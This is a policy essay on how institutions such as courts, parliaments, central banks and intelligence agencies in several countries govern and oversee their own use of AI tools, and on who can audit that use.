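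Some tribunals had no supervisor. Warby called them "orphans" because they were outside the unified tribunal system that the panel covered, but performed judicial functions that the Information Commissioner could not supervise. By the time he wrote, the panel had made progress in bringing some of them under its supervision.

### England's rules for judges who use AI

The panel supervises the handling of personal data, not AI as such. The judiciary has separate AI guidance, first published in December 2023. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), tells judges to report a data incident if they disclose personal data to an AI tool. It also says judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. A litigant may therefore never learn that a judge used AI.

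On 9 October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It bans AI from determining the outcome of a case and from displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The judge responsible must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and have web access switched off.

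These rules would have prohibited the way staff in both American chambers used public chatbots. The judiciary has also tested AI for summarising, transcribing and redacting documents, building chronologies and analysing case material. The pilots examined how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Publishing the pilots' error rates would let outsiders judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

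The ban on AI displacing a judge's reasoning will be hard to apply to summaries. A judge saves little time if they check every line of an AI-generated chronology against the documents, but may miss an omission if they check only a sample. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) describes an easier case, in which the judge writes the judgment and an AI tool then suggests how to anonymise it. The judge can compare each suggestion with a text they already know well.

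A central steering group will assess new tools before judges can use them, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. It will consider legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection problems, and people can escalate concerns to it. The lead judge for AI chairs the group, so the person responsible for the judiciary's AI policy also leads the review of each tool. This is a reasonable way to coordinate adoption, but it provides only weak independent oversight.

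In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The assistants will analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial, Scottish Legal News reports. The law keeps an independent regulator away from judges' work to protect them from outside influence, yet a government department provides tools that help them prepare cases. A ministry could influence many cases through how such a tool ranks or summarises material, without contacting a judge. The steering group needs to be able to refuse a ministry's product or change how it works.

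Ministers leave the supervision to judges. When a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of AI in the courts, Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, replied that the independent judiciary had "their own procedures and policies", according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). Natalie Byrom raises a related concern in a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, arguing that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology providers by default, according to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default*.

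### Brazil's National Council of Justice

Brazil has given its peer body much more power. The National Council of Justice supervises the administration and finances of the courts and can discipline judges. Nine of its 15 members are judges, and the others are two prosecutors, two lawyers and two citizens chosen by Congress. The president of the Supreme Federal Court chairs the council, but it has no authority over that court.

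In March 2025 the council adopted Resolution 615, which binds the courts under its supervision and replaced a resolution from 2020. It sorts AI systems into three classes:

- **Excessive risk**, which the resolution bans. Examples are systems that predict from someone's traits or behaviour whether they will commit a crime, and systems that recognise emotions from biometric data.
- **High risk**, which includes systems that assess evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to the facts. Courts must assess the impact of these systems, monitor them continuously and audit them regularly.
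- **Low risk**, which includes transcription, anonymisation and the production of supporting text for rulings, as long as the judge supervises the work and settles the final version.

Brazil defines low-risk AI broadly. Judgment-drafting software is high-risk in the EU, but a similar tool in Brazil can avoid the strictest duties because a judge makes the final decision. This safeguard depends on the judge reviewing the draft thoroughly, which is doubtful in courts with heavy caseloads.

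Each court classifies its own systems, but the council's national AI committee can reclassify them. Courts must also register their systems on a national platform called Sinapses. Judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to draft it, but the court's computer system must record the use automatically, for monitoring and possible audit. Neither the American courts' interim guidance nor the English position statement is known to require such a log. The log would let an auditor find every ruling that a faulty tool had helped to draft, but it would not show that an intern had used a private ChatGPT account, as one did in Neals's chambers.

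Evidence of compliance is limited. The council's 2023 survey counted 140 AI projects in Brazilian courts, which gave it at least a rough inventory before the new resolution but did not show whether courts audit their high-risk systems or correct the faults they find. In the same year, the council's inspectorate opened an investigation into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. As in the American cases, a lawyer for the losing side had spotted them. The council has the power to discipline judges, so the inquiry did not depend on a senator's letter.

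### Expertise and leniency

Judges are well placed to recognise some AI failures. An experienced judge can tell when a summary omits the argument that decides the case, which a data protection official might miss. A judge can also question a colleague without giving the government influence over a ruling.

Legal skill does not help much with testing software. Warby's qualification for the English panel was long experience of media and data protection law. To find out whether a research tool systematically favours one kind of litigant, a court needs someone who can run it on hundreds of comparable cases and analyse the results. A panel of three judges that meets quarterly could commission such a test but is unlikely to run it themselves.

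It is harder to establish whether judges are too lenient with colleagues. The Dutch complaint led to a better policy, and the English panel's figures do not include how many complaints it upheld, so neither answers the question. Both systems create the conditions for leniency, because the people who decide complaints work in the same small profession as the person complained about. Regularly publishing upheld complaints and their consequences, without names if necessary, would make it possible to test the suspicion with little harm to judicial independence.

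## Parliaments that set their own rules for AI

The GDPR prevents data protection authorities from supervising courts when they decide cases, but it has no such exemption for parliaments. Several European parliaments nonetheless believed they were exempt, partly because of the separation of powers, the principle that government bodies should not control the legislature. The same principle underlies parliamentary privilege, which stops courts and police from questioning members about their legislative work. The protection is stronger in the United States, where Congress sets its own rules on AI without an outside regulator.

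### What parliamentary privilege covers

England's Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning "proceedings in Parliament". The US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause similarly protects members of Congress, who "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. US courts also apply the clause to other legislative acts, including voting, drafting bills and gathering evidence for committees. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court extended it to aides when they do work that would be protected if the member did it.

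An aide who uses a chatbot to draft a bill or summarise testimony for a hearing is therefore almost certainly protected. A witness whose testimony the chatbot distorts cannot sue over the summary, and prosecutors cannot use the summary as evidence against the member. The clause does not cover press releases, newsletters or help for constituents dealing with government agencies, so an AI-written reply to a constituent has much less protection. The difference matters little in practice, because no regulator supervises those replies either. M-25-21, the federal Privacy Act and the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to Congress.

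Privilege can also limit investigators' access to records. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FBI agents searching a congressman's office in a bribery investigation had violated the clause by reviewing legislative papers before he could claim privilege. By the same reasoning, agents who seized an aide's chatbot history would have to let the member withhold the parts about legislation. Another appeals court has since rejected this reading of the clause, and no court appears to have ruled on chat logs stored by an AI company.

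Privilege has limits in Britain too. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court allowed members of Parliament to be prosecuted for false expenses claims, because claiming expenses is not part of parliamentary proceedings. Privilege would probably not protect a parliament's payroll or recruitment software either.

### The Austrian witness

The clearest test of a parliament's claim to be exempt from data protection law came from Austria. In 2018 the National Council, the lower house, set up a committee of inquiry to investigate whether politicians had influenced the BVT, then the country's domestic intelligence agency. That September the committee questioned a police officer in front of journalists. He asked for anonymity, but parliament published the minutes on its website with his full name. In April 2019 he complained to the Austrian data protection authority, explaining that he worked undercover against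 street crime.

The authority refused to consider the complaint, reasoning that the separation of powers barred it, as part of the executive, from scrutinising the legislature. An Austrian court overruled it, the authority appealed, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, as case C-33/22. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024), the court rejected all three arguments for an exemption.

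The first argument was that a committee of inquiry does purely parliamentary work and is therefore outside EU law. The court replied that the GDPR's exclusions depend on the activity, not the institution carrying it out. It had already applied the GDPR to the petitions committee of a German state parliament in 2020. But it had said then that the committee contributed only indirectly to parliamentary work, so parliaments could still argue that their core work was exempt.

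The second argument was that the committee's work concerned national security, which the GDPR excludes. The court held that investigating political influence over an intelligence agency does not in itself safeguard national security, but it left the Austrian court to confirm the facts. A country can pass a law that restricts data rights for security reasons, but the committee did not appear to have claimed that security required it to publish the officer's name.

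On the last argument, about the regulator, the court pointed out that EU legislators had expressly barred data protection authorities from supervising judicial work but had set no such bar for parliaments. Austria was free to create a separate authority for its parliament, but it had only one authority, which therefore had the power to hear the complaint, whatever the Austrian constitution provided.

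The Austrian Parliament, the government and the regulator had all wrongly believed that Parliament was exempt. Parliament later acknowledged that both its chambers had assumed the GDPR did not apply to their legislative work. Some other chambers held similar views. *Case C-33/22 Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde confirms that the GDPR has general application* (Mc Cullagh, 2024) describes two surveys by a network of parliamentary researchers. In the first, which covered 40 chambers shortly after the GDPR took effect, 67% thought the law applied to them, 21% thought it did not and the rest were undecided. In the second, in 2021, 60% of the chambers that replied accepted supervision by their national authority and 24% did not.

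Although the ruling is about personal data, it applies to much of what a parliament might do with AI. A committee processes personal data when it uses software to transcribe witnesses or summarise their evidence, and so does a member's office when it sorts letters from constituents. The GDPR does not apply to using an AI tool to draft a clause on fishing quotas, because that involves no personal data.

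### Austria's supervisor for parliament

Austria responded by creating a second data protection authority, the Parlamentarisches Datenschutzkomitee, which has supervised parliament since January 2025. Its first annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht des Parlamentarischen Datenschutzkomitees 2025* (2026), lists five part-time members. Both chambers must approve the members by a two-thirds majority, and serving politicians and those who left office within the past five years are ineligible. The first members are two academics, a retired judge, a consultant and a legal manager at an IT company. The authority is therefore made up of outsiders, whereas most of the judges' panels elsewhere in Europe are peer bodies.

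In June 2025, more than six years after the police officer complained, the authority partly upheld his complaint and ordered the National Council to remove his name within four weeks. In its first year, the authority handled 14 complaints, including four inherited from the older regulator. It closed eight, two of which it partly upheld.

Another case shows how an outsider can check secret material. A man wanted to know what data a public body held on him, and the body claimed a legal exemption. The authority made the body hand over all the data, examined the files in private and told him that they contained no specific accusations against him. He withdrew his complaint. An outsider could check an AI system's logs in the same way.

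The authority would find it harder to examine the system itself. Its staff are two lawyers and administrators, equivalent to 3.5 full-time employees. Austria has also named it as one of the bodies that can request documents about high-risk systems under the AI Act and ask the market surveillance authority to test them, but this power adds little because legislative work is not on the high-risk list.

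Germany has considered a weaker arrangement. Researchers at the Bundestag (2024), the German parliament, examined whether the federal data protection commissioner could keep supervising members' political work if a parliamentary body had a say in particular cases. This "parliamentary reservation" looks hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which requires supervisors to be completely independent.

### How the US Congress approves AI tools

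Each chamber of Congress makes its own rules. In March 2024 the House of Representatives banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services. Six months later the House adopted a general AI policy, which the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) presents as a foundation for later rules. The policy lets any staff member propose a tool and sets out how the House evaluates proposals. It also sets principles for responsible use and defines the allowed uses, according to a later report by the Committee on House Administration (2024).

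The House then reversed its ban. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that Copilot would become available and that the House was evaluating business versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. FedScoop reported that an internal working group had earlier tested ChatGPT with dozens of House offices.

The Senate issued its own AI policy in October 2025 and set up an AI Governance Board. In March 2026 the chief information officer for the sergeant at arms, whose office runs the Senate's computer systems, approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work. Every Senate user gets Copilot and either ChatGPT or Gemini at no cost to their office, according to testimony published by the Senate Appropriations Committee. The sergeant at arms asked for a further $2.8 million to keep paying for licences.

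By August 2026, House staff could use the same three assistants and Claude, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Staff were using AI to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Senators and their aides still had no access to tools more advanced than chatbots, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). This restriction protects Senate data, but it leaves senators debating how to regulate systems they cannot use at work.

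In both chambers, the officials who approve the tools answer to the members who use them. This can protect data reasonably well, since members do not want their own plans to leak, but it does less to ensure that staff know the rules. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told a House subcommittee in March that staff in every training session said they were unsure what was permitted. The House's AI centre had no dedicated staff or funding, and security reviews were too slow to keep up with new products.

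The public knows which assistants are approved, roughly what they cost, and the outlines of the House policy. Some of this came from journalists, including the Senate memo, which became public when 404 Media printed its text in *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. Neither chamber is known to publish an inventory of how its members' offices use AI, although most executive agencies must publish one.

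### The European Parliament's devices

The European Parliament has an outside supervisor for both data protection and the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In January 2022, after some of the Parliament's own members complained, the EDPS reprimanded the Parliament because its COVID-19 test booking website had sent visitors' data to the United States without adequate protection.

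The Parliament's main known restriction on AI, however, came from its IT department, which disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff in February 2026. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reported that the department could not guarantee the safety of functions such as writing assistants. Some sent data to outside servers for tasks the device could have done itself, according to an internal email quoted in Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*. The department was still working out how much data the suppliers received.

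The block left third-party apps mostly unaffected, according to Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns*, so a member could presumably still paste a confidential draft into a chatbot app. The Parliament declined to tell Politico which features it had disabled, but the EDPS can demand an answer where personal data is involved. US journalists and voters have no such regulator to turn to with questions about Congress.

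### International guidelines

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* in December 2024. The guidelines advise parliaments to keep people in charge of decisions, begin with small and low-risk projects, train members and staff, and make a senior person responsible for AI. They are voluntary, and the organisation does not inspect parliaments. They are probably most useful to small parliaments that lack the specialists to write a policy from scratch.

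### Voters, journalists and rival parties as overseers

Legislatures question other institutions about AI more readily than they answer questions about their own use of it. Grassley's letters to the two judges are one example. In October 2026 the most senior minority-party members of two House committees asked for a briefing on President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations, according to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). They asked about document retention, supplier contracts and cybersecurity.

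Congress would itself struggle to answer the question about documents. The Presidential Records Act requires presidents to preserve their official records, but members of Congress own their offices' papers and may destroy them. The same presumably applies to chat histories. An outsider who wanted to know how an aide had used AI on a bill could find that someone had deleted the record without breaking any rule.

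Voters can remove a member, which no regulator can do, but they rarely have the information to judge a member's use of AI. Journalists have obtained the Senate memo and the European Parliament's email, and have reported how widely congressional staff use chatbots. Their evidence comes from leaks and from what members choose to tell them, so it covers the rules and a few incidents but not everyday work.

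One incident involved an AI-generated summary from the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida. Luna responded that "most staff use it" and told The Washington Post that many used ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, according to the Inquirer. The Inquirer does not list Grok among the approved assistants. Either that list is incomplete or some staff use unapproved tools and a member was willing to tell a reporter so. Luna did not seem embarrassed by the exposure, and exposure works as a check only if it is embarrassing.

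Rival parties have the strongest motive to look for mistakes. They read each other's bills and amendments closely, so they are likely to notice a false quotation in a speech or a broken cross-reference in an amendment. But they cannot see work that never leaves a member's office. If an AI assistant sorts a thousand letters about a hospital closure and puts a third of them in the wrong category, the member gets a false picture of local opinion, and the constituents do not find out why they were ignored.

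The same is true of briefings. As in the courts, a summary can mislead by what it omits, and many offices rely on the same few assistants, so one flaw could affect both parties. The companies that supply these assistants also have a direct interest in how Congress regulates AI. No public evidence shows that any supplier has biased its product's answers on that subject, but the current arrangements probably wouldn't reveal it if one had. A chamber could have its own technical staff test for this, which would give no outsider power over its members. The staff could run the approved assistants on old hearings and publish how the summaries compare with the transcripts.

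## AI inside the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve

Central banks can check some of their AI more easily than parliaments can, because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area, and the Federal Reserve (Fed) sets them for the United States. Both also supervise commercial banks. Outside auditors can examine much of that supervision, but very little of the work behind rate decisions.

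The Fed has two parts, which follow different rules on AI. The Board of Governors in Washington is a federal agency, while the 12 regional Reserve Banks are separate corporations. The governors and some Reserve Bank presidents vote on interest rates in the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC).

### Office work, bank supervision and interest rates

Most central bank staff use AI for office work. Christopher Waller, the governor who oversees the Reserve Banks, said in a February speech, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (2026), that every Reserve Bank employee has an AI assistant for drafting and summarising, and that hundreds of developers use coding assistants. One developer told him that a two-day task now takes two hours. Waller said that using AI "is not optional" and that the Reserve Banks are adding it to employees' performance goals.

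The Federal Reserve Board's public *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists 38 uses, of which 16 were in operation, seven were pilots and 15 were in development. The Board's bank supervision division accounts for 21 of them, including a search engine for bank examiners, software that flags odd figures in banks' reports, and a model that sorts small banks by risk to decide how intensively to examine them. The ECB has similar tools, including Athena, which its supervisors use to search and summarise millions of pages about banks, according to ECB Banking Supervision.

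A few tools relate more closely to decisions about interest rates, which the FOMC, not the tools, makes by vote. Since 2019 the Board's monetary affairs division has run a model that estimates the probability of an "economic event" in the next twelve months. The inventory does not specify the event, but it is presumably a recession. The same division uses AI to measure how optimistic banks sound in calls with investors. Other economists at the Board use AI to track supply bottlenecks.

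The boundary between support work and policy work is not always clear. The Fed restricts the use of AI on sensitive policy information, and Waller's example of AI-summarised briefing papers concerned "non-FOMC" material. American Banker's *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails* quotes him as saying, "They won't even let me use it to clean up my email." But analysts at the Reserve Banks also use AI to find themes in notes of conversations with businesses. The Beige Book, a report on regional conditions that the Fed publishes before each FOMC meeting, draws on such conversations. If the software misses the first complaints about rising wages, a tool that the Fed treats as office support could affect a rate decision.

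### The ECB's inflation model

The ECB has described in some detail a machine learning forecasting model that it began using in its regular analysis at the end of 2022. The bank had underestimated inflation for years and was late to raise rates, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB looks to AI to better understand inflation after big misses* (2023). The model uses about 60 variables, including wages, costs and financial conditions, according to Crowdfund Insider's *European Central Bank (ECB) Leverages AI for Real-Time Inflation Risk Tracking* (2026). Traditional models typically use only a handful.

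The model is a quantile regression forest, made up of many decision trees that each sort past periods into groups with similar conditions, such as fast wage growth and cheap energy. To make a forecast, the model finds the groups that resemble the present and uses the inflation rates that followed those periods. It keeps the full spread of these outcomes rather than just averaging them as an ordinary forest would, so economists get a range as well as a middle value.

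ECB staff compare this range with their official projection. If the projection is near the bottom of the range, inflation is more likely to exceed the projection than to fall below it. In the examples that the ECB chose to publish, inflation exceeded the projection when the model had indicated this risk, and projections near the middle of the range were more accurate.

Slides by the ECB (2025) give a more cautious assessment. Over the full period, the model was about as accurate as the best linear models, though it did particularly well on core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices such as energy. Its forecasts closely tracked the official projections, which include staff judgement. This is reassuring about the model's quality, but it also means the model may repeat the staff's mistakes, so it is only a limited check on their judgement.

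### Who can examine the ECB

Article 27.2 of the ECB's statute limits the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, to examining the "operational efficiency of the management" of the bank. The court could ask whether the ECB overpaid for an AI system or finished it late, but not whether a forecast led to a bad rate decision. It is less clear whether the court could audit how the ECB tests its inflation model, though this seems to fit the wording as long as the auditors do not judge the resulting policy.

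The auditors have had trouble getting documents even about bank supervision, where their mandate is stronger. They struggled to obtain evidence for a 2016 audit, and the ECB denied them documents for a later audit on crisis management, according to Public Finance Focus' *EU auditors demand access to European Central Bank documents*. The court's president, Klaus-Heiner Lehne, wanted full access to supervisory work but said, "We are not seeking to audit monetary policy." The two institutions signed an agreement on sharing supervisory information in October 2019. The auditors are not known to have published a report on the ECB's AI.

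The EDPS, the data protection regulator for EU institutions, can demand information from the ECB, enter its premises and ban it from processing personal data. These powers have no exception for monetary policy. The ECB could not resist them merely by citing its independence, because in 2003 the Court of Justice annulled an ECB decision that let only the bank's internal auditors investigate fraud, excluding the EU's anti-fraud office.

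But the EDPS needs a legal basis to examine an AI system. It has one for Athena if the documents contain personal data, for example about bank directors. The inflation model uses economic statistics, which are not personal data, and monetary policy is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The regulator with the strongest powers over the ECB therefore has little basis for examining the AI closest to interest-rate decisions.

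### Who can examine the Federal Reserve

GAO, Congress's auditor, can audit the Fed, but a federal statute, 31 U.S.C. 714(b), bars it from auditing "deliberations, decisions, or actions on monetary policy matters", transactions directed by the FOMC, and discussions of these subjects among governors and Fed staff. GAO could therefore examine the model that rates small banks, including whether it gave a low-risk rating to a bank that later failed. It probably could not examine how economists presented the recession model's results to the governors.

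The Board also has an inspector general, a watchdog office inside the agency that has legal powers to investigate it and must report to Congress. The inspector general can get closer to monetary policy than GAO can. It has audited the system that stores FOMC participants' economic projections before their release, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Audit Highlights*. But the Fed chair can stop an audit, such as one of a forecasting model, if it requires sensitive information about policy deliberations, including documents behind a decision, and disclosure could move markets. The chair must explain this in writing, and the inspector general forwards the explanation to Congress.

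In April 2025, the Federal Reserve OIG's *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025) added AI to its list of the problems most likely to hamper the agency. This is the inspector general's main published finding about the Board's AI. The Board had appointed an acting chief AI officer and written a policy, but had no formal overall plan for investing in AI technology and staff. Most of its AI work was research and testing with public data. The inspector general wanted the Board to keep developing its procedures for model validation, code review and security before relying on AI more widely. The office based the finding on discussions with managers and its general knowledge of the agency, not on testing a model.

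No audit of the Board's AI seems to have followed. None appears in the highlights of the Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers April to September, or in the office's *Ongoing Work* as of early December. The office is, however, checking the security of a file system used by the Board's economists, including those in monetary affairs.

The inspector general also recently found that the Board does not effectively identify and manage insider risks, and that a departing employee may have removed classified FOMC information. An AI assistant with access to confidential files would help a disloyal employee find such material faster.

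### The federal AI rules that apply to the Fed

The Board appears to be legally obliged to publish its inventory and file a compliance plan, since both M-25-21 and the AI in Government Act cover it. The Federal Reserve's *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum* acknowledges that the memorandum "directs the Board" to submit the plan. (The Board renamed its AI programme in October 2026 after an executive order introduced the term "super intelligence".) But the White House has little power to enforce these duties because the Fed funds itself rather than relying on Congress for its budget.

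The Reserve Banks have more freedom in how they use AI than the Board does. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) covers the Board's work and the tasks that the Board delegates to the Reserve Banks. It doesn't seem to cover a Reserve Bank's own economic research or the advice the bank gives its president before an FOMC vote. Waller promised "rigorous model validation" and human accountability at the Reserve Banks, but for this work they appear to follow their own policy, not a federal rule.

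Even the Board has to report little about forecasting under the federal rules. It rated none of its 38 published uses as high-impact, so it left the inventory's section on risk management blank. That rating is defensible for the recession model because, although a rate decision affects every borrower, the model is only one of many inputs and is hardly a "principal basis" for the decision. With that section blank, the public can learn that the model exists, when it started and which division runs it, but not how accurate it has been or who has tested it. The White House's reporting rules also allow the Board to withhold uses from the public list.

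The Board's AI programme team keeps the inventory, reviews each proposed use and approves or rejects it. The chief AI officer must personally approve any high-impact use. Security software can detect and shut down unauthorised AI on the Board's computers. The Board also plans to use AI agents to look for errors and invented content in the output of other AI tools, with human experts reviewing uses before they start.

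### Three lines of defence for one forecasting model

Because outsiders have so little access, the quality of a central bank's AI depends mostly on internal checks. The fullest guidance on these checks is *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), a non-binding report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. A task force from central banks in the Americas, including the Fed but not the ECB, wrote the report. The task force found no entirely new way to manage AI risks and recommends adapting the "three lines of defence" that banks already use: the people who run a system, the risk managers who challenge them, and the internal auditors who check both.

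For example, the first line for the ECB's inflation model is the economists who build and use it. They would enter it in the bank's inventory, so that managers know it exists, and test it on periods left out of its training data. They would also watch for data drift, a change in the economy that makes past patterns less useful.

Drift is a serious problem for this kind of model. A basic forest can only recombine outcomes from its training data. Euro-area inflation had hardly exceeded 4% before 2021 but peaked at 10.6% in October 2022, so a forest trained only on the earlier years could not have forecast that peak, however clear the warning signs were. The economists would need to tell policymakers about this limit and retrain the model as new data arrive.

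The second line consists of risk managers and validators. The BIS task force wants validators to be clearly separate from the people who develop or use a model. A validator would rerun the forecasts using only the figures available at the time, because statisticians later revise many of them and the revised data would make the model look better than it was. The validator would also remove groups of variables to see whether the results depend heavily on any one group, and compare the model with a simpler one.

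Checking the range takes longer. If inflation should fall within it 80% of the time, a sound model would miss about four times in 20 quarters. Nine misses would be strong evidence of a fault because, if misses are independent, a sound model would have nine or more only about 1% of the time. Six would be weak evidence, since a sound model would have six or more about 20% of the time. Twenty quarters is five years, and the ECB has used its model regularly for only about four.

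The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the institution that reports to its leadership or board. Its auditors would check that the model was in the inventory, that it was validated before policymakers relied on the results, that the validators were free to object, and that someone fixed the faults they found. Auditors would not usually rebuild the model. The BIS task force also expects them to examine security, fairness and transparency.

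This system can catch technical mistakes that no outsider would see, but everyone in it works for the same bank, so validators may hesitate to criticise a model that senior economists like. The task force also warns that specialised AI staff are hard to recruit and keep. At commercial banks, an outside supervisor can read the validation reports and demand changes. Neither the ECB nor the Fed has an outside supervisor who can do this for models that inform monetary policy.

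### Whether published forecasts expose bad models

A defender of the present arrangements could reply that central banks already publish enough to expose a bad model. The ECB publishes staff projections every quarter and an account of each rate meeting about four weeks afterwards. The Fed publishes minutes after three weeks, and meeting transcripts and staff forecasts after about five years. Anyone can compare the forecasts with actual inflation. This publicity has had some effect, since the ECB's well-known errors were part of the reason it turned to AI.

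But a forecast error alone does not show what caused it. If inflation turns out two percentage points above the projection, the model may have misread the evidence, or it may have worked correctly with wrong data. Staff may have overruled a good model, and a committee can set the wrong rate even with a good forecast. ECB economists attributed much of their underestimate of inflation in 2021 and 2022 to energy prices, for which their projections use assumptions from futures markets. Staff can also correct a faulty model's output, so that the published forecast looks fine but the fault remains.

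The reply also applies only to forecasts. When an AI tool summarises internal bank documents or interviews with businesses, no later statistic shows whether the summary was fair.

Publication is therefore a good check on a central bank's overall performance but a poor one on its AI. A central bank could make it a better check on the AI by saving each model's unedited output and input data at every rate meeting and releasing them later. Outside economists could then separate the model's errors from those of the staff and the committee. This would not be radical, since the Fed already releases its staff forecasts after a delay, and old model output is unlikely to move markets. A five-year delay would be too long because the bank might have replaced the model by then.

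## Reviewers with security clearance in Canada and Britain

Canada and Britain let a few outsiders with security clearance review their intelligence agencies. An agency cannot release old model output for the public to test, as a central bank could, because the output might show whom it was watching. The reviewers read an agency's files, question its staff, report to ministers or parliament, and publish their findings without the classified parts. Everyone else has to trust their conclusions without seeing all the evidence. Neither country belongs to the EU, whose AI Act would exempt intelligence work anyway.

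### Canada's review of AI

Canada's main cleared reviewer is the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA). It can examine all the work of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats such as terrorism and espionage, and of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. It can also examine national security work in any other federal department. NSIRA can only recommend changes, but if it finds that an activity may have broken the law, it must tell the responsible minister.

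On 27 October 2025, NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, announced a review of AI in a letter to Prime Minister Mark Carney and 12 other ministers. According to the letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the reviewers will examine how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence work. The definition matters because a department that regards a pattern-matching tool as ordinary software may never put it through its AI checks. NSIRA wants the review to produce a baseline for later reviews and a list of gaps and risks.

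The law entitles NSIRA to all the information that departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences, which are mainly records of ministers' deliberations. The reviewers can ask for documents, interviews and access to systems, and they may inspect some systems themselves, though NSIRA has not committed to doing so. Inspection is the most valuable of these powers for AI, because even where a policy requires analysts to check every output, only the system's logs would show how often they changed anything.

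Deschamps copied the letter to 22 senior officials. They include the heads of CSIS, the CSE, the armed forces and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but also those of the food inspection, nuclear safety and public health agencies. Because the review covers so many organisations, NSIRA can find AI where few people would look for it, but can probably examine only a few systems closely.

NSIRA's last known update listed the review as in progress, and no report on AI seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NSIRA's other reports suggest a long wait. *Watchdog finds problems with spy service's use of legal authority* (Bronskill, 2026) describes one that became public in September 2026 and covered CSIS operations from 2022 and 2023. That report found that CSIS may have broken the law in using a power that lets its employees commit certain offences. NSIRA is evidently willing to publish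 unwelcome findings, but after a similar delay its AI report could describe tools that the agencies no longer use.

### What Canada's agencies disclose

In 2024 the federal National Security Transparency Advisory Group called on the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their current and planned uses of AI. CSIS and the CSE agreed that openness about AI was important but said their work limited what they could disclose, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CJME.

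The agencies have since described some uses of AI. The table draws on another Canadian Press article, from January 2026, which the freedom of information group FIPA republished.

| Organisation | Disclosed uses of AI |
|---|---|
| CSIS | Planned pilots for transcription, translation and document analysis, and a chatbot for drafting and summarising |
| CSE | Detecting cyberthreats and classifying malware |
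| RCMP | Matching faces in images that it lawfully obtained as evidence |
| Global Affairs Canada | Searching documents and monitoring new ones for topics, people and places |
| Immigration department | Face recognition to detect passport fraud |
| Transport Canada | Monitoring public sources for threats to passenger aircraft (in development) |

The uses that CSIS and the CSE disclosed are mostly clerical or defensive. The CSE's strategy also mentions analysing more data faster, but the public does not learn whether a model helps to choose whose communications an analyst reads. The agencies have a good reason to hide the details of such a model, since a target who knew which patterns it detects could avoid them. That reason is much weaker for a general description, such as "software that ranks foreign phone numbers for an analyst's attention". The advisory group's proposal therefore seems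 workable if the descriptions leave out data sources and selection criteria.

CSIS told The Canadian Press that people always review AI output. It also assesses the risks of each proposed tool and takes legal advice from the Justice Department. The CSE promises rigorous testing, gradual expansion and expert "humans in the loop", and acknowledges that the technology makes mistakes. These safeguards are sensible, but how well they work depends on the task. For example, an analyst who cannot read Farsi cannot check a translation from it. A cleared reviewer could have a linguist check a sample of the translations analysts have approved.

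### Britain's commissioner and his technical advisers

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, can stop some surveillance before it starts. He leads a group of judicial commissioners, all serving or former senior judges. For the most intrusive powers, a minister first decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a commissioner must then normally approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. (Canada has a separate Intelligence Commissioner who approves some CSIS and CSE activities in advance.)

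According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the British commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024 and sought clarification in 93 cases, most of which they approved after receiving more information or a revised application. IPCO, Leveson's office, also carried out 393 inspections that year. It oversees about 600 public authorities, only a few of which are intelligence agencies.

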